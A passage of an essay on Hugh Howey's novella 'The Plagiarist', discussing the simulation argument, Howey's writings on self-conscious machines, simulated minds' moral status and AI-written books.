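The first half of this skips a step, because people could live in a single simulated world without almost everyone being simulated. The second half starts by supposing that we aren't simulated, so it doesn't show that we probably are. The reply therefore offers some defence of the three-way conclusion but very little support for the simulation hypothesis.

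Adam could object further that every simulated person he knows of lives in a world below his. He is certainly not one of them, so he could fairly ask what counting them tells him about himself. The best answer is that a scholar in any simulated world that runs its own simulations could use the same argument to conclude, wrongly, that they weren't simulated. Before looking at the details of his world, Adam had no reason to expect it to be at the top, and he has since noticed no details that only a world at the top would have.

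Looking for better evidence might even be risky. Bostrom agrees with Greene that we probably shouldn't run an experiment that could prove we are simulated. If our simulators want to know how unsimulated civilisations develop, a world whose people have discovered the truth is less useful to them, and they might shut it down. Philosophical arguments don't carry this risk because unsimulated people come up with them too, so Adam could safely have used one to work out whether he was probably simulated.

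## What has Howey said about the story and about machine minds?

Howey has written and talked a good deal about artificial minds, but much less about "The Plagiarist". In *Machine Learning*, the story is followed by an author's note. According to Fantasy Literature, the notes in that book explain where each story came from and what he wanted to achieve with it. One Goodreads reviewer, who gave the collection three stars, found the notes more engaging than the stories.

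In a podcast interview on Podchaser, Howey recalls writing "The Plagiarist" and falling in love with the 15,000-word form. He was explaining how he came to write *Wool*, his most famous story, which he had first imagined as a novel while he was busy with other books. His experience with "The Plagiarist" may therefore have influenced the original length of *Wool*.

Howey also wrote on *Ask the Author*, a question page on Goodreads, that he had the rest of "The Plagiarist" "mapped out" but hadn't had time to write it. The answer is undated, but it is probably from around 2014, because the page describes the graphic novel of *Wool*, which came out that year, as forthcoming. No sequel seems to have appeared since.

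That remark makes the ending look less final. Howey was contrasting *Wool*, whose first short story was originally the entire plot, with works where he had more in mind as he wrote the first part. He apparently thought of Adam's discovery as the end of a first part. A second part could have followed Amanda home to her own world or explained what happened to Adam's, but Howey hasn't said what he planned.

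### Machines instead of aliens

Howey wrote *Why I Write About AI* while he was assembling the collection, so in 2017 or a little earlier. He noticed that the nearly 90,000 words of short fiction he had gathered included many stories about artificial intelligence and, by his count, only one about aliens, though a commenter reminded him of another. In the post, he tries to work out why.

Howey thinks speculative fiction is at its best when it comments on human life from a different perspective. He expects the minds we build to offer one, because they will be different enough to teach us something and similar enough to understand us. Aliens could also offer one, but he doesn't believe we will ever meet any, and he thinks they would be too unlike us to say anything deep about our condition.

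The similarity also makes them unsettling. Howey thinks people fear and loathe those who are slightly different from them more than those who are very different. For example, he says religious sects fight each other more fiercely than separate religions do. He also says that people on street bikes and people on Harleys don't wave to each other, though a motorcyclist immediately objected to this.

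He then predicts strong AI (machines with general intelligence) within fifty to a hundred years. He expects it to bring clean energy, medical miracles and an end to war and poverty. He says it will also have learned from our culture and will know us completely, like "a perfectly polished mirror". He doesn't think it will make war on us. He says we expect it to because we would do so in its place, and that we should be ashamed of this. He thinks we should be wary of shame itself, or how we will see ourselves next to something close to ethical perfection.

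The end of this argument is weaker than the beginning. If the machines think as we do and grow out of our history, it isn't clear why they wouldn't inherit our violence. Howey assumes they will be better than us but doesn't explain how.

Howey lists "The Plagiarist" among his AI stories, but it fits the argument only partly. Nobody reports that the people of Hammond are wiser or kinder than the people of Adam's world. The story does include the mirror, since Adam spends years looking at simulated people without recognising himself. It also includes the shame, in a more ordinary form, because he has read too many great novels to finish one of his own.

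The forecast, which puts strong AI between 2067 and 2117 if counted from 2017, is now mainly of historical interest. By March 2024 Howey was much less willing to set limits. He told the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *Hugh Howey, Author of Silo and Wool*, that anything people said about AI would turn out wrong, and that he found it hilarious when they said what it would never do. In *The End of an Era*, Howey (2026) writes that AI is now about as good at writing as humans are, or at least good enough to cause confusion. He had been predicting AI-written books good enough to start a bidding war, but thought they were a few years off.

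### A recipe for a self-conscious machine

Howey's essay most relevant to Belatrix is *How to Build a Self-Conscious Machine*, published in *Wired* in October 2017. He argues that engineers could already build such a machine easily but shouldn't bother.

His explanation begins with theory of mind, the ability to guess what other people are thinking, including what they think of us. Humans depend on this ability so heavily that they can't turn it off, so they also use it on themselves. The brain observes what its own body does, such as taking a second helping, and makes up a reason. According to Howey, the reason is almost always wrong, partly because the brain is a collection of modules that barely communicate and partly because people prefer flattering explanations. He thinks self-consciousness is this running commentary, narrowed by language into a single stream, and that it is a purposeless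 side effect of useful abilities.

The recipe therefore has three ingredients: a body that responds to its surroundings, a means of communication, and an algorithm that guesses why the machine does what it does and usually gets it wrong. Howey imagines a self-driving car that has learned to guess what other cars are trying to do. The engineers then have it interpret its own behaviour without access to its GPS or its owner's phone. It stops to charge at a gas station every day, although its battery is already at 85 percent, and concludes that it is being prudent, perhaps in case of a hurricane. It actually stops there so that its owner can go inside and eat a microwaved gordita. The car is also stubborn, adopting its first explanation at a likelihood of 50 percent but needing 75 percent to give it up.

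Adam is a lot like this car. He explains what he is doing as visiting simulated worlds from the real one. He can't see the facts that would correct this explanation, and he keeps believing it despite a growing number of hints. Howey compares human beings in the essay to "a puppet who has convinced himself he has no strings". Adam, whom he had written six years earlier, fits that description.

Belatrix would probably qualify as well. Howey's recipe calls for a physical body and hers is simulated, but he is flexible about the parts as long as they work. For example, he accepts a few hundred indicator lights as a language.

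All this concerns self-consciousness, though, and the harder question about Belatrix is whether she has any experiences. Howey treats the two as different, saying that most animals are conscious but only some are self-conscious. The car would have beliefs about itself, but the recipe doesn't explain why being the car would feel like anything. A commenter on his website raised a similar problem, pointing out that robots already have bodies, language and justifications, and doubting that they are conscious. Howey's evidence is also weaker than his conclusion. He cites patients whose brain hemispheres no longer communicate and who confidently invent reasons for choices they can't account for, but this doesn't show that everyone else's explanations are almost always wrong. A follower of Searle or Seth could accept everything Howey says about self-deception and still deny that Belatrix feels anything.

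Howey's case against building a self-conscious machine is that it would be useless. He imagines a rich enthusiast who pays for one hoping it will cure cancer, but ends up with a confused car. He expects companies to avoid such machines because they would be worse at their jobs. He doesn't discuss whether it would be unkind to make such a muddled mind, or wrong to scrap it afterwards.

Adam's university is an exception to this commercial argument because it wants novels, and people who misunderstand themselves and each other are good at writing them. Howey describes the human condition as the outcome of millions of years of machine learning by genes. If a simulated world ran for long enough with something like natural selection, self-deceiving novelists might emerge without anyone planning them.

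### Children, spouses and algorithms

Howey comes closer to the moral question when he writes about how people will feel towards machines. In his August 2016 essay "Like Unto Children", he complained about the formula "Man makes machine, machine destroys man" and asked whether we might be wrong about how we will feel about our creations. Gabbler's summary of his answer, in *Gods in Our Machines*, is that we should welcome robots because they will be like our children. Schwitzgebel and Garza also use parenthood as a model, but they use it as a source of duties, which would hold even for a creator who felt nothing. Feelings are less dependable, since Adam loves Belatrix but the people who decide what to delete have presumably never met her.

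Several other stories in *Machine Learning* are sympathetic to machines. In the title story, people program robots to feel pain and fear so that they will protect themselves, and then ignore the pain and fear. Two others follow an android, Daniel, and the lawyer who marries him. According to the book blog Tzer Island, Howey says in his afterword to these stories that however much progress we make in recognising the worth of others and their claim to equal rights, there is always more to make. This is the closest he comes to a statement about the rights of artificial people. But it is general, and the reviewer connects the stories with the argument over gay marriage, so the androids may mainly stand for human minorities.

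Howey's 2017 essay also describes vegetarianism as a practice in which our algorithms come to see "entire other classes of algorithms as worthy of respect and protection". Someone who thinks of both people and animals as algorithms, and who approves of protecting animals, would find it hard to explain why Belatrix shouldn't get the same protection. Howey doesn't draw that conclusion in the essay, which is about machines that drive cars and read tissue scans.

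### Souls and "meat-books"

Howey made his most direct statement about minds and computation in the 2024 interview with Ferriss. He said that people face an existential crisis when they realise that what they do is computational. "Our brains are large language models," he said, and "We can replicate the human soul in a lot of ways." He admitted that he was having a hard time with this himself, although he was in favour of it.

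The comparison is loose as neuroscience, because a language model learns to predict text, while a brain also has to keep a body alive. But the idea behind it is close to the computational functionalism that must be true for Belatrix to have a mind. Howey asserts it in conversation without arguing for it, so his remark is better evidence of what he believes than of whether the idea is true.

In the same interview he said he believes in an objective moral truth, something close to the golden rule. His best argument was that people are the same everywhere. He had sailed to remote islands and found that people there love their children and laugh much as he does. The *Iliad* still moves him, although its author lived in a distant culture. The same argument could be made for Hammond, whose novels move readers in a world their authors have never heard of.

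By 2026 Howey had turned his attention to machines as authors. He discusses a first novel that lost its $2.4 million advance after questions about whether AI had written it. He expects publishers to stop caring about this over time, and most readers to care as little about it as they now do about which imprint published a book. He thinks some readers will seek out machine-written books, as some chess fans follow a favourite engine. Others will insist on what he calls "meat-books", and authors may have to livestream their writing to prove that they wrote their books themselves.

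Adam's customers know where his books come from, and they already behave like most of the readers in this forecast. Tzer Island writes that in the novella, discovering literature has replaced creating it, to the dismay of writers who still create their own. In 2026, Howey advised such writers to write for love, as Adam does with his haiku.

In the novella, Adam may be robbing an author inside the machine. In the 2026 post, Howey is concerned with harm to human writers, above all newcomers whom nobody will believe, and he doesn't ask whether the machine is owed anything. He may think that present systems have no one inside them to owe, but he doesn't say so. Howey has been plagiarized himself. He told Ferriss that people had copied whole books of his, changed the title and cover, and put them on sale.

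### How far the novella speaks for him

In *Ask the Author*, Howey says that he starts with a message he wants to explore and builds the characters and the world around it. He doesn't mind if readers miss the message, as long as he knows it's there. So "The Plagiarist" probably has a message, but it could just as easily be about self-publishing, or about neglecting real people for virtual ones, as about the treatment of simulated minds.

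His plots are also an unreliable guide to his beliefs. "Executable", which is on the same list of AI stories, has household appliances rising against humanity, starting with a Roomba. In the post that contains the list, he says that AI will not go to war with us. He evidently used a premise he didn't believe, at least for a joke, and the simulated world above Adam's could be another. His 2024 remarks about brains and souls make it likely that he thinks a simulated person like Belatrix is possible, but they don't establish that he thinks he is simulated himself.

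Howey doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the simulation argument or on whether simulated people would have rights. His 2017 essay mentions Bostrom only as someone who worries about dangerous AI. The host of the podcast Middle Grade Ninja jokingly announced Howey's return visit as "proving reality is a simulation".

When Howey talked to Ferriss about how everything ends, he considered only physics. He said we know "for sure" that the universe will either collapse or run down. Anyone who took the simulation hypothesis seriously would have to add that somebody might switch us off first. But Howey described the collapse as the loss of "every memory, every relic, every manuscript", which is very close to the haiku about the erasure of all that is written. That poem may have less to do with servers than with his fear of how the ordinary universe will end.
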